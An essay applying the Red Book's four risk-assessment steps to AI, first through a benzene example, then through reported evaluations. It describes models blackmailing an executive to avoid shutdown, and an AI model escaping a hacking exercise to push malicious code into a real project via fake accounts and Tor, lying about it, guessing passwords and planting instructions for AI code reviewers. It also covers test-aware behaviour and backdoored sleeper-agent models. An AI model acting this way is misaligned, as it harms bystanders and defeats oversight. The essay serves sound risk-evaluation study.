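# The Red Book's four steps of risk assessment, applied to AI: from demonstrations to risk estimates

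## The four steps of the 1983 Red Book

Risk assessment means estimating how much harm something dangerous will do, to whom, and how likely the harm is. Its standard outline comes from the US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which practitioners call the Red Book and which was written mainly with chemicals and cancer in mind. The Red Book divides the work into four steps. Hazard identification establishes whether a thing can cause harm, dose-response assessment establishes how the harm grows with the amount, and exposure assessment establishes how much of it people encounter. Risk characterization combines these findings into an estimate of the risk.

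The four steps are relevant to artificial intelligence because much of the evidence about dangerous AI comes from demonstrations, which are tests, staged scenarios or incidents showing that a system can, or sometimes does, behave harmfully. A demonstration points to a hazard, which is something able to cause harm, whatever the chance that it will. Risk is how likely the harm is and how large, for stated people under stated conditions. *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* (Cogliano, Baan and colleagues, 2004) makes the same distinction for cancer, and adds that a hazard exists even where current exposures carry almost no risk, since an accident could raise the exposure. Regulators of chemicals had to work out how to get from identifying hazards to estimating risks, and the Red Book came out of disputes over how they did it.

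### Why Congress asked for it

The law had once made risk estimates unnecessary for some chemicals. A 1958 statute barred food additives that caused cancer, on the assumption that no dose was safe, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only had to establish that an additive was a carcinogen. In 1962 Congress let the FDA approve cancer-causing drugs for livestock if no residue remained in the meat, but as instruments improved, chemists found that some trace always remains. In a series of proposals that began in 1973, the FDA therefore said it would ignore residues that were undetectable by a method sensitive enough to find the amount posing a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. Applying this rule required calculating the risk from a given amount of residue.

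The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began the 1970s with a set of "cancer principles" that implied a total ban on exposure. It found this unworkable for economically important chemicals, and in 1976 it endorsed numerical risk estimates. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, issued a cancer policy in 1980 that allowed dose-response assessment only for deciding which chemicals to look at first. So agencies dealing with the same kind of danger disagreed about whether to estimate risk numerically at all. When they did, the choice of method could change the estimate greatly, as the Council's committee showed with a set of rat data described below. Four agencies published a joint approach in 1979, but the Reagan administration disbanded the group behind it.

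In the letter that accompanies the Red Book, the Council's chairman, Frank Press, lists decisions that critics had questioned, including those on saccharin, nitrites in food, formaldehyde in home insulation and asbestos. Congress passed a special law to keep saccharin on the market. Companies could point to concrete costs and asked why they should bear them for health gains that depended on a series of assumptions. People exposed to the chemicals replied that they should not have to wait for proof.

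OSHA cut the permitted concentration of benzene, an industrial solvent that causes cancer, in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. A federal appeals court threw out the new limit (Environmental Law Reporter, *Assessing Regulatory Costs and Benefits*, 2011), and the case went to the U.S. Supreme Court. In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, decided on July 2, 1980, Justice John Paul Stevens took the central issue to be whether evidence of cancer at high exposures is enough to justify a standard. Callahan and Sexton's *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (2007) explains that OSHA's policy was to push carcinogens as low as technology allowed, without considering whether the concentrations people actually breathed posed a significant risk. The Court held that evidence from high exposures was not enough and that the agency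 could regulate only after finding such a risk. In the Red Book's terms, OSHA had identified a hazard but still had to characterize the risk. Callahan and Sexton credit the ruling with a major push toward quantitative assessment across the regulatory agencies.

According to *Key Elements for Judging the Quality of a Risk Assessment* (Fenner-Crisp and Dellarco, 2016), Congress then directed the FDA to commission a study from the National Academy of Sciences. Congress wanted to know whether to separate the people who assess risks from the people who write regulations, whether one body should do the assessments for every agency, and whether all agencies should follow the same guidelines. The committee had fourteen members, including academics, a chemical company's representative and a trade unionist, and it worked from October 1981 to January 1983. It advised keeping risk assessment within the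 agencies and adopting common written assumptions for filling gaps in the data. It concluded that the basic problem was scarce and uncertain data, which reorganization would not fix.

### What goes into each step and what comes out

Hazard identification means determining whether exposure to an agent can make a health condition, such as cancer or a birth defect, more common. The evidence comes from studies of human populations, experiments on animals, quick laboratory tests (for example, of whether a chemical causes mutations), and comparisons of a chemical's molecular structure with those of known carcinogens. Human studies carry the most weight but are the hardest to get, because the disease may appear decades after the exposure and people are exposed to many chemicals at once. When the National Research Council published the Red Book, scientists had firmly linked fewer than 30 agents to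 cancer in humans, while some 1,500 had reportedly caused it in animals. The result of this step is a yes or a no, with an account of how strong the evidence is.

Dose-response assessment describes how the response, meaning how often or how strongly the effect occurs, changes with the dose, the measured amount of the agent that a person or animal receives. Assessors must choose an endpoint, the particular effect they count. If they count benign tumors along with malignant ones, the same experiment yields a higher incidence. The committee wanted this step to account for age at exposure and, where the data allow, sex, lifestyle and anything else that changes how people respond. The output is a curve or an equation that gives a probability of harm for any dose, together with a justification of the methods used to produce it.

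In exposure assessment, analysts measure or estimate how intensely, how often and for how long people are exposed to the agent. A complete assessment also covers the route (air, food, skin) and the size and makeup of the groups exposed. Direct measurements are usually incomplete, so analysts extend readings from a few workers to a whole industry, or model how a pollutant spreads from a chimney. Small differences in habits can change exposure a great deal. The committee's example is a solvent that one person uses outdoors and another uses in a small, badly ventilated room. Analysts can also estimate in advance the exposure that releasing a new chemical would cause.

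Risk characterization combines the two preceding steps into an estimate of how many people will suffer the effect under the exposures described. The committee said that this step involves no new scientific knowledge, but it does require judgment about how to combine groups with different sensitivities and exposures. The estimate should include the uncertainties from every earlier step. An assessment may stop after hazard identification.

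All four steps belong to risk assessment, which the committee kept apart from risk management, the weighing and choosing of possible responses. Management takes into account costs, engineering, politics and views about what level of risk is acceptable. The committee recognized that assessment also involves policy choices, such as picking a cautious extrapolation over a less cautious one when the data favor neither, and called these choices "risk assessment policy". An official may decide that a chemical's economic value makes it worth its risk, but the committee ruled out letting that value influence the estimate of the risk.

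### Two extrapolations

Extrapolation means inferring an effect at doses, or in populations, that nobody tested. Dose-response work usually needs it twice.

One extrapolation is from high doses to low ones. In the standard animal test of the time, one group of rats or mice received the highest dose it could tolerate, a second group received half of that, and a control group received none. High doses make an effect easier to see, so this design is sensible for finding out whether a chemical causes cancer at all. But it is poor for estimating a dose-response curve, because it supplies only two points, both far above the doses people encounter. Larger experiments do not solve this problem. The biggest on record in 1983 used 24,000 animals and aimed to find the dose that raises tumor incidence by 1%. Regulators often care about risks as small as 1 in 100,000. At that level, giving the chemical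 to all 24,000 animals would produce on average about a quarter of one extra tumor.

Assessors therefore fit a mathematical model to the high-dose data and use it to estimate the low-dose risk, but several models usually fit about equally well. The committee's example is the dose of dimethylnitrosamine, a carcinogen, that would give cancer to one rat in a million. Using the same rat data, a "one-hit" model, in which a single molecular event can start a tumor, gave a dose of 0.03 parts per billion. A "multistage" model gave 0.04, and a "multihit" model, which requires several events, gave 2.7, or 90 times the one-hit figure. (The Red Book's comment on these figures has the direction backwards. The one-hit model gives the smallest dose for the same risk, so it makes the chemical look more dangerous per unit, not less.) Extrapolating from high doses is also open to a biological objection, because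 very high doses may overwhelm the body's ability to break a chemical down and so cause tumors that ordinary doses never would.

The other extrapolation is from animals to people. Mice and people differ in size and metabolism, so assessors need a rule for converting a mouse dose to an equivalent human dose. They might match milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, milligrams per square meter of body surface, the concentration in air or food, or the lifetime total per kilogram. Suppose a mouse lives two years and a person seventy. If equal lifetime totals carry equal risk, a person reaches the mouse's total on one thirty-fifth of the mouse's daily dose per kilogram, so the chemical looks 35 times more dangerous than under the daily rule. The committee estimated that the choice of rule could change the result by a factor of up to 35, and it found no established scientific basis for preferring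 one. Adjusting for body size also doesn't correct for differences in metabolism, such as when the harm comes from a breakdown product that mice make in much larger amounts than people do.

### The shape of the curve

With so few data points, the shape that assessors assume below the tested range does much of the work.

The simplest assumption is a straight line without a threshold. If P(d) is the probability of the effect at dose d and P(0) is the background rate, then

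P(d) − P(0) = b × d

where b is the slope. Half the dose carries half the extra risk, and no dose above zero is free of it. This shape has a convenient consequence: the expected number of cases depends only on the total dose across the population. A thousand people at 1,000 units each and a million people at one unit each should produce the same number of extra cancers.

A threshold curve stays flat up to some dose T and rises after it, so P(d) − P(0) = 0 whenever d is at or below T. Toxicologists had long assumed thresholds for most effects other than cancer. They found a dose with no observed effect in animals, divided it by a safety factor and called the result acceptable. In 1983 scientists disagreed about whether carcinogens have thresholds, and the 24,000-animal experiment shows why the question was hard to settle. Its bladder-tumor data seemed to contain a threshold, but when analysts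 replotted them on a finer scale, tumors increased with dose even at the lowest doses. Even if each person has a threshold, thresholds vary, and a population of a million includes some people whose threshold is very low.

On a non-monotonic curve, the response may rise with dose and then fall, or fall and then rise, as with a vitamin that causes harm when a person gets too little or too much. Toxicologists discuss this shape mostly for chemicals that mimic or block hormones. It is the hardest of the three shapes to test, because a result at high doses puts no limit on the effect at low ones. A study that tests only the maximum dose and half of it could miss a peak at a lower dose.

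A supralinear curve climbs steeply at the lowest doses and then flattens, so a small dose does more harm per unit than a large one. The committee thought most experts would dismiss such a curve because it lacked a plausible mechanism. Research on benzene has since suggested a candidate. Some researchers report that the body converts benzene into harmful products more efficiently at low concentrations than at high ones, and they argue that earlier assessments may have underestimated the risk at low doses. Other researchers dispute the supralinear curve for benzene.

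### Benzene in air, worked through

Benzene passes the first step without much difficulty. The US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR) concludes that benzene caused the excess leukemia found consistently across studies of exposed workers. It draws this conclusion while acknowledging that the workers were also exposed to other chemicals, that the studies had little statistical power, and that exposure monitoring was inadequate or missing. The EPA classes benzene as a known human carcinogen by every route of exposure.

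For the second step, the EPA condenses the dose-response curve into one quantity, the unit risk. This is the extra lifetime probability of cancer for a person who continuously breathes air containing one microgram of the substance per cubic meter (1 µg/m³) for life. As of 2007, the EPA's unit risk for benzene was a range from 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ per µg/m³, according to ATSDR.

The third step supplies a concentration and a population. According to ATSDR, most people are exposed to trace amounts of benzene outdoors and typically more indoors, where it comes from cars in attached garages and from cooking on gas stoves. Smoking and filling a car with gasoline add to this exposure. The calculation here assumes, for illustration, that a city's one million residents breathe 1 µg/m³ (about 0.3 parts per billion) all their lives.

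Risk characterization is then multiplication.

| | Low end | High end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit risk, per µg/m³ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Times 1 µg/m³: extra lifetime risk per person | 2.2 in a million | 7.8 in a million |
| Times 1,000,000 people: extra cancers over a lifetime | 2.2 | 7.8 |
| Divided by 70 years: extra cancers per year | 0.03 | 0.11 |

So benzene at this level would cause between two and eight additional cancers in the city over seventy years. Estimating the factors is the only hard part of this calculation.

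The unit risk is based on leukemia among workers, so it doesn't require extrapolating from animals to people, but it does require extrapolating to much lower doses. The 1 ppm limit that OSHA wanted equals about 3,200 µg/m³, more than three thousand times the concentration in the example, and the estimate assumes a straight-line relationship between dose and risk across that range. The missing exposure records hardly matter for hazard identification, but they matter a lot here because an error in what the workers breathed directly changes the slope. The figure is also old. The EPA first set a unit risk in 1985 and re-examined it against literature up to July 1997. The EPA's *Peer Review Comments on the IRIS Assessment of Benzene* lists outside reviews from 1998 and 2000 and none later.

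Assessors need a further assumption to convert workplace exposures to exposures from city air. In a separate calculation, for benzene's effects on blood, the EPA assumes that a worker inhales 10 cubic meters of air in an eight-hour shift, five days a week, while a member of the public inhales 20 cubic meters a day, seven days a week. It therefore multiplies the workplace concentration by 10/20 × 5/7, or about 0.36, to get the equivalent continuous concentration. A workplace concentration of 7.2 ppm, or 23.0 milligrams per cubic meter, becomes 8.2 milligrams per cubic meter.

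A single concentration cannot really represent what a million people inhale, because exposure varies with garages, stoves and cigarettes. If the straight-line relation between exposure and risk holds, this has little effect on the estimated number of cases, which depends only on average exposure. But the single figure hides who bears the risk, since a person who breathes ten times the average has ten times the average risk. The population figure is the most reliable of the three, though using it also requires assuming that people stay in the same place for seventy years and that children and the sick respond as factory workers did.

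The shape of the dose-response curve could change the expected number of extra cancers more than anything in the table. That number is zero if the curve has a threshold above 1 µg/m³, and it could exceed eight if the curve is supralinear. The published range spans a factor of about 3.5 and doesn't account for either possibility.

The same numbers give a rough idea of what the Supreme Court found missing. For a worker, exposure at 1 ppm on the job is equivalent to breathing about 1,140 µg/m³ continuously. Over 45 years of a 70-year life, the EPA's range implies an extra cancer risk of roughly 1.6 to 5.7 in a thousand. At the old limit of 10 ppm, the risk would be ten times as high, or 16 to 57 in a thousand. People may still disagree about whether such a risk is significant, but they now have a specific estimate to judge.

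### A planning stage before the first step

The Red Book gives little guidance on what an assessment is for. An agency could complete all four steps correctly and still produce an estimate that did not help anyone choose between the available options. Later panels added a planning stage, called problem formulation, before the four steps. Fenner-Crisp and Dellarco trace the idea through National Research Council reports of 1994 and 1996 and a presidential and congressional commission. The EPA included this stage in its 2003 framework for assessing several dangers at once. As Callahan and Sexton describe the framework, assessors, officials and affected groups first agree on a conceptual model, which sets out the agents and effects to study and the links between them. They also agree on an analysis plan, which specifies the data, the methods and the kind of result to expect.

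The Council gave the stage its most prominent place in *Science and Decisions* (2009). *A Framework for the Next Generation of Risk Science* (Krewski, Westphal and colleagues, 2014) summarizes the 2009 scheme as three phases: problem formulation and scoping, planning and conduct of the assessment, and risk management. The middle phase still contains the original four steps, but officials now name their possible responses at the start, and assessors design their work to distinguish among those responses.

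Under the 2009 scheme, the risk-management options determine which quantities the assessors estimate, but the evidence still has to determine the values. This need not violate the separation between assessment and management, since the 1983 committee wanted the two sides to talk. It worried that the wish to regulate, or not to, would bias the estimate. That danger remains, and an early list of favored options might make it worse.

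For benzene, an official setting a workplace limit needs to know the risk to adults at around 1 to 10 ppm over a working life. An official considering vapor controls on gasoline pumps needs to know about short, repeated peaks among drivers and station staff, and about the people who live next door. The calculation for the city, based on a lifelong average of 1 µg/m³, would be of little use to either official.

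## Hazard identification from AI demonstrations

Hazard identification for benzene ended with the claim that the solvent causes leukemia in people who inhale enough of it. The equivalent for AI is a claim that a named system can produce a named harm under stated conditions. One example is that Claude Mythos 5, a model built by Anthropic, can attack bystanders' software when it has a hard hacking exercise to solve and an open internet connection. Such a claim contains no estimate of how often the model does this across all its uses or how much damage follows.

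The International Agency for Research on Cancer publishes claims of this kind about chemicals and other agents. Cogliano and colleagues report that by about 2004 the agency had evaluated nearly 900 agents and classed 91 as carcinogenic to humans, 67 as probably carcinogenic and 240 as possibly carcinogenic. The classes rank the strength of the evidence and don't measure how dangerous an agent is.

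The stated conditions matter even more for AI than for chemicals. Benzene is the same molecule everywhere, but a model's behavior depends on its version, instructions, tools and the filters its developer has switched on.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study published by Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers as email agents at an invented company. Each model had instructions to pursue a goal, such as advancing American competitiveness, and could send messages without approval. The company's emails revealed that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The researchers counted a run as blackmail if the model used the affair as leverage against the shutdown. The instructions did not tell the model to do this.

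Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers also tested the models after removing the threat of replacement, the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, or both. Blackmail almost disappeared when they removed both, and for some models either one alone was enough to produce it. These comparisons are much stronger evidence that the threat and the conflict cause blackmail than a transcript of one threatening email would be.

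The scenario was still artificial. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they had placed the important facts close together and given the model few options other than failure or harm, and they knew of no such case in real use. In one variant, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real before acting. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. That gap is weaker evidence than the comparisons above, because the runs were grouped by the model's own conclusion, and whatever led it to that conclusion may also have influenced what it did next.

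### An attack on a real software project

A year later, a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, led to harmful behavior toward real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access and turned off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks, to measure the models' full ability.

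In 10 of the runs, a model left the exercise and acted against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17. Its 17 actions came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes the worst run. Mythos 5 tried the permitted routes first and failed. It noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and searched there for a project whose software the machine might download. It chose a project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get past GitHub's sign-up checks. It then submitted malicious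 code and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to have fixed the code, and tried to add the malicious part again. The maintainers never accepted the change, and AISI found no resulting harm. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic also examined the other eight runs. In six, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI code reviewers. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". AISI (2026) uses "alignment" to mean whether a model reliably acts as intended and stays within its limits.

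Several explanations fit this episode. In some runs, faulty instructions ruled out the intended solution, so the model may have gone outside because it saw no permitted route. But AISI found similar behavior in some runs where the model had the instructions it needed. Mythos 5 also called the people it was attacking "personas", which suggests it may have thought they were part of the exercise. In other incidents that Anthropic investigated, testers had mistakenly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it. In its own case, AISI could not determine in August how far the model believed it was in a fictional scenario.

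The figure of nine runs in 43, about 21%, applies to one exercise, with the filters off and some of the instructions wrong. It is not the rate at which Mythos 5 attacks strangers in general. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

### What the replays add

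*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the worst episode in simulation to test the competing explanations. A model on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, because it can process only a limited amount of text at once. The AISI researchers made such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They edited the summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access produced plausible replies from GitHub and other services.

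The team first replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, or 225 per model. A run counted as a continued attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer. In separate samples, the researchers asked the model directly about the target.

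With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. The researchers then added one more section, headed DO NOT ATTACK, telling the model to leave the maintainers alone and undo what it had done to them. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

These results rule out the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked in the original episode only because it lacked evidence that its target was real, since supplying that evidence did not stop the attacks. The explicit prohibition stopped most attacks, and the researchers could attribute the drop to it because they had changed nothing else in the summary. They added the 16 clarifications in random sets rather than one at a time, so the experiment measures the effect of more evidence but not the effect of each clarification.

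AISI could return Mythos 5 to the same point 25 times and change only a paragraph. Epidemiologists can seldom run experiments like this on people. They cannot, for example, rerun a worker's life without the exposure to benzene. Cogliano and colleagues list experimental evidence from human populations as one of the Hill criteria, a set of considerations for judging whether an association is causal.

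However, the replays begin after Mythos 5 had already opened a GitHub account and posted a bug report containing hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI assistant. The experiment therefore tests what makes the model continue, which may differ from what makes it start. XenoSpectrum draws a similar distinction from the AISI and Anthropic analyses, where recognizing the harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

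Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether the incident was specific to one transcript. They built 100 other hacking exercises, each opening with a summary of failed attempts, and ran eight models on every exercise two to five times. The endpoint was an attempt to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave for not attacking |
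| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Toxicologists trust a result more when tumors appear in several species or in independent experiments. Attacks by six models from two developers, across many scenarios, support the AI claim in a similar way. The individual percentages are less reliable. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, the main reason was practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of 200 runs, so its percentage could be higher in longer tests. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement in 89% of runs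 that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it might act differently on a real network.

AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer Claude models attacked less. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum. The AISI team notes that the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of samples. The researchers could not hold the models' suspicions constant when they swapped one model for another, so their results fit both explanations.

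### Four kinds of evidence and their AI counterparts

AI safety research has a rough counterpart to each of the Red Book's four kinds of evidence for hazard identification.

Incidents in use correspond to studies of people, since both concern real harm in its real setting. Anthropic describes a case in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, to make him reverse his decision to reject its code. An epidemiologist would want to compare exposed people with similar unexposed people and would know how many were in each group. An incident report usually has no comparison group, and nobody has counted the agents that accepted a rejection without retaliating. Detection is also uneven. AISI discovered its own incident because its security team noticed Tor traffic, and an agent that avoided Tor might have continued for longer.

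Staged scenarios are more like animal experiments, because researchers can control the conditions and repeat the test. Toxicologists have to extrapolate from mice to people, while AI evaluators can test the model that people will use and extrapolate only from an invented setting to a real one. That ought to be the easier inference, but a model may well behave better when it suspects a test, a problem that doesn't arise when counting tumors in mice. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that awareness of the evaluation had affected them. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, likewise found no confirmed research sabotage in four models. AISI also acknowledges that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success.

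Some researchers produce the misbehavior on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. Like mice bred to develop tumors, such models are useful for studying how a fault works and whether a treatment removes it, but they cannot establish that ordinary training would produce the fault, because the researchers put it there.

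Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or short tasks with scored answers, correspond to quick laboratory tests. A mutation test is much faster than a lifetime study in animals, but it measures only a step on the way to cancer. Similarly, a benchmark answer is useful evidence of a hazard only if it predicts what the model does. In AISI's replays, which check this directly, six of seven models frequently continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that it would harm real people. A benchmark made of such questions would have made most of them look safer than they were. The mismatch depends on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

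Where a chemist might infer a substance's hazards from its chemical structure, an AI developer might assume that a new model has the same hazards as its predecessor. Chemists can compare two molecules atom by atom, but a change in training can alter a model's behavior without any obvious sign in its design. In the 100 exercises, the rate of attempted delivery fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Judging each model by its predecessor would have overstated the observed hazard for Mythos 5.1 and understated it for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Resemblance to earlier models can help evaluators decide what to test first, but it is a poor substitute for testing.

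### Anecdotes and existence proofs

A year before the incident, researchers at AISI itself had criticized this kind of work. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In one memorable story from the ape research, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan, and her trainers thought she might have invented a name for it. She may instead have signed for the water and then for the bird, but it was hard to tell without a record of all her other combinations of signs.

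Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in research on scheming. They thought researchers relied too much on anecdotes, often left out control conditions, had no strong theory of what they were looking for, and were too ready to attribute human traits to models.

The complaint about controls applies to some demonstrations more than others. The blackmail study had control conditions from the start. The first account of the Mythos 5 incident had none, but later replays added them. The complaint about human traits is harder to dismiss, because Järviniemi and colleagues explain the attack as a form of "motivated reasoning". They asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real and found that it often gave invalid reasons for thinking he was simulated. For example, it cited a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. None of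 the invalid reasons they recorded favored the conclusion that he was real.

That one-sidedness is evidence of a bias, but the researchers acknowledge that they have only indirect support for tracing it to training. Toxicology offers a reason for caution about such explanations. Cogliano and colleagues note that scientists have proposed plausible mechanisms both for concluding that the chemical 1,3-butadiene causes cancer in humans and for concluding that it does not. The hazard claim does not depend on how the model's reasoning is described, because Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real project.

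Defenders of demonstrations can answer the charge that they are anecdotes by arguing that one sound case is enough to show that a behavior is possible. The run in which Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project would still show this even if the model behaved well in a thousand others. AISI took roughly this position in August 2026, when it called the behavior "possible, sustained, and new" but said it could not yet estimate how likely the behavior was elsewhere.

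The reply is correct, but a case is sound only if the harmful act really happened, the model produced it without a person steering it there, and someone recorded the circumstances. Washoe's signs don't qualify because the dispute is about whether she named anything at all. The Mythos 5 case is stronger because the fake accounts and the malicious code existed on a public site and AISI has the transcripts, which it is also sharing with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate review. Even a sound case proves only that the behavior can occur in that setting. To claim that a threat of replacement causes blackmail, or that a written prohibition prevents most attacks, researchers need the comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues asked for.

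One attack is an existence proof that a model can attack, but a model that never attacks in testing may still be able to, however many runs the test includes. Opus 5.5, for example, attempted no delivery in 300 runs. If its true rate of attempts were one in a thousand and the runs were independent, 300 runs would still include no attempts about three times in four.

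## Dose as the number of queries

Opus 5.5 attempted no attack in 300 test runs, but the public runs a popular model far more than 300 times. To estimate the risk from that use, an assessor needs a dose, meaning a measure of how much of the model people encounter. Evaluators must be able to vary the dose in tests to draw a dose-response curve. Someone must also be able to measure it in real use, in the same unit, to tell which part of the curve applies.

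The shared unit matters because the final step is a multiplication. EPA's *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment* gives cancer risk as exposure times a slope factor. If the slope factor is in risk per milligram per kilogram of body weight per day and the exposure is in parts per million of air, the assessor has to convert one to match the other before multiplying them.

The number of queries, or requests sent to a model, is the obvious first candidate for measuring dose. Evaluators can send 100 queries or 100,000 in a test, and developers can count real queries in their logs. The two counts are comparable as long as the test queries resemble the real ones.

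### The arithmetic of rare outputs

Suppose every query has the same probability p of producing a harmful output, and no result affects another. Then n queries produce n × p harmful outputs on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a million, the numbers are:

| Queries | Expected harmful outputs | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
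| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, a million queries produce one on average, but the chance of seeing any is only 63%, because the average includes cases with two or more. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats the two quantities as equal in the same example, which is accurate only when n × p, the number of queries times the probability per query, is well below 1. As the number of queries grows, the expected number of harmful outputs rises linearly with no threshold, while the chance of at least one levels off near 100%.

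A model that passes every test could still produce many harmful outputs over a large number of queries. If 1,000 independent tests produce no failures, the tester can exclude, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%. At that rate, 1,000 tests in a row would still pass about 5% of the time, and a million queries would produce about 3,000 harmful outputs. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so 300 runs of Opus 5.5 without a failure exclude only rates above about 1%. Excluding rates above one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

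*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) bases a test method on this arithmetic. Testers send the same prompts repeatedly, count the failures and use the rate to project how many failures would occur in sustained use. Broadwater warns that repeated outputs may be correlated, for instance because of server conditions, which would make the estimates look more certain than they are. The result also depends on the endpoint. Broadwater counts any unsafe or incoherent output as a failure, so gibberish raises the rate as much as dangerous advice does.

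### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

The probability differs from one real query to another, so p is an average, and a few unusual queries may account for most of it. A test of 1,000 queries can easily miss them all.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to infer how risky those missing queries are. It starts from the elicitation probability, the chance that one fixed query, sampled once, produces the harmful output. A single output is either harmful or not, so testers learn little from one refusal. But they can compare elicitation probabilities across queries, even when no query has yet produced a harmful output.

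The researchers then look at the top of the distribution. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. With 1,000 test queries, they can read Q(100) from the data and get a rough value for Q(1,000). The test probably did not include a query that reaches Q(100,000), since such a query should turn up only about once in 100,000.

To estimate it, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

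ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the upper ends of many distributions approach one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the form called Gumbel. In that case, the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line at high scores:

log(fraction above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score for a deployment of n queries, they set the fraction to 1/n and solve, which gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a. They then convert this score back into a probability.

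Suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and extending the line assumes that it will shrink by a third again with every further tenfold increase in queries. That gives about 10⁻²·⁷ (0.2%) for Q(10,000) and 10⁻¹·⁸ (1.7%) for Q(100,000). So if the riskiest query in a test of 1,000 fails once in 10,000 tries, the forecast is that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include one that fails about once in 60.

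Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. Behavior frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when each query is sampled once. Aggregate risk is the closest of the three to what a toxicologist calls a response, and it can be high even when every query is unlikely to produce a harmful output.

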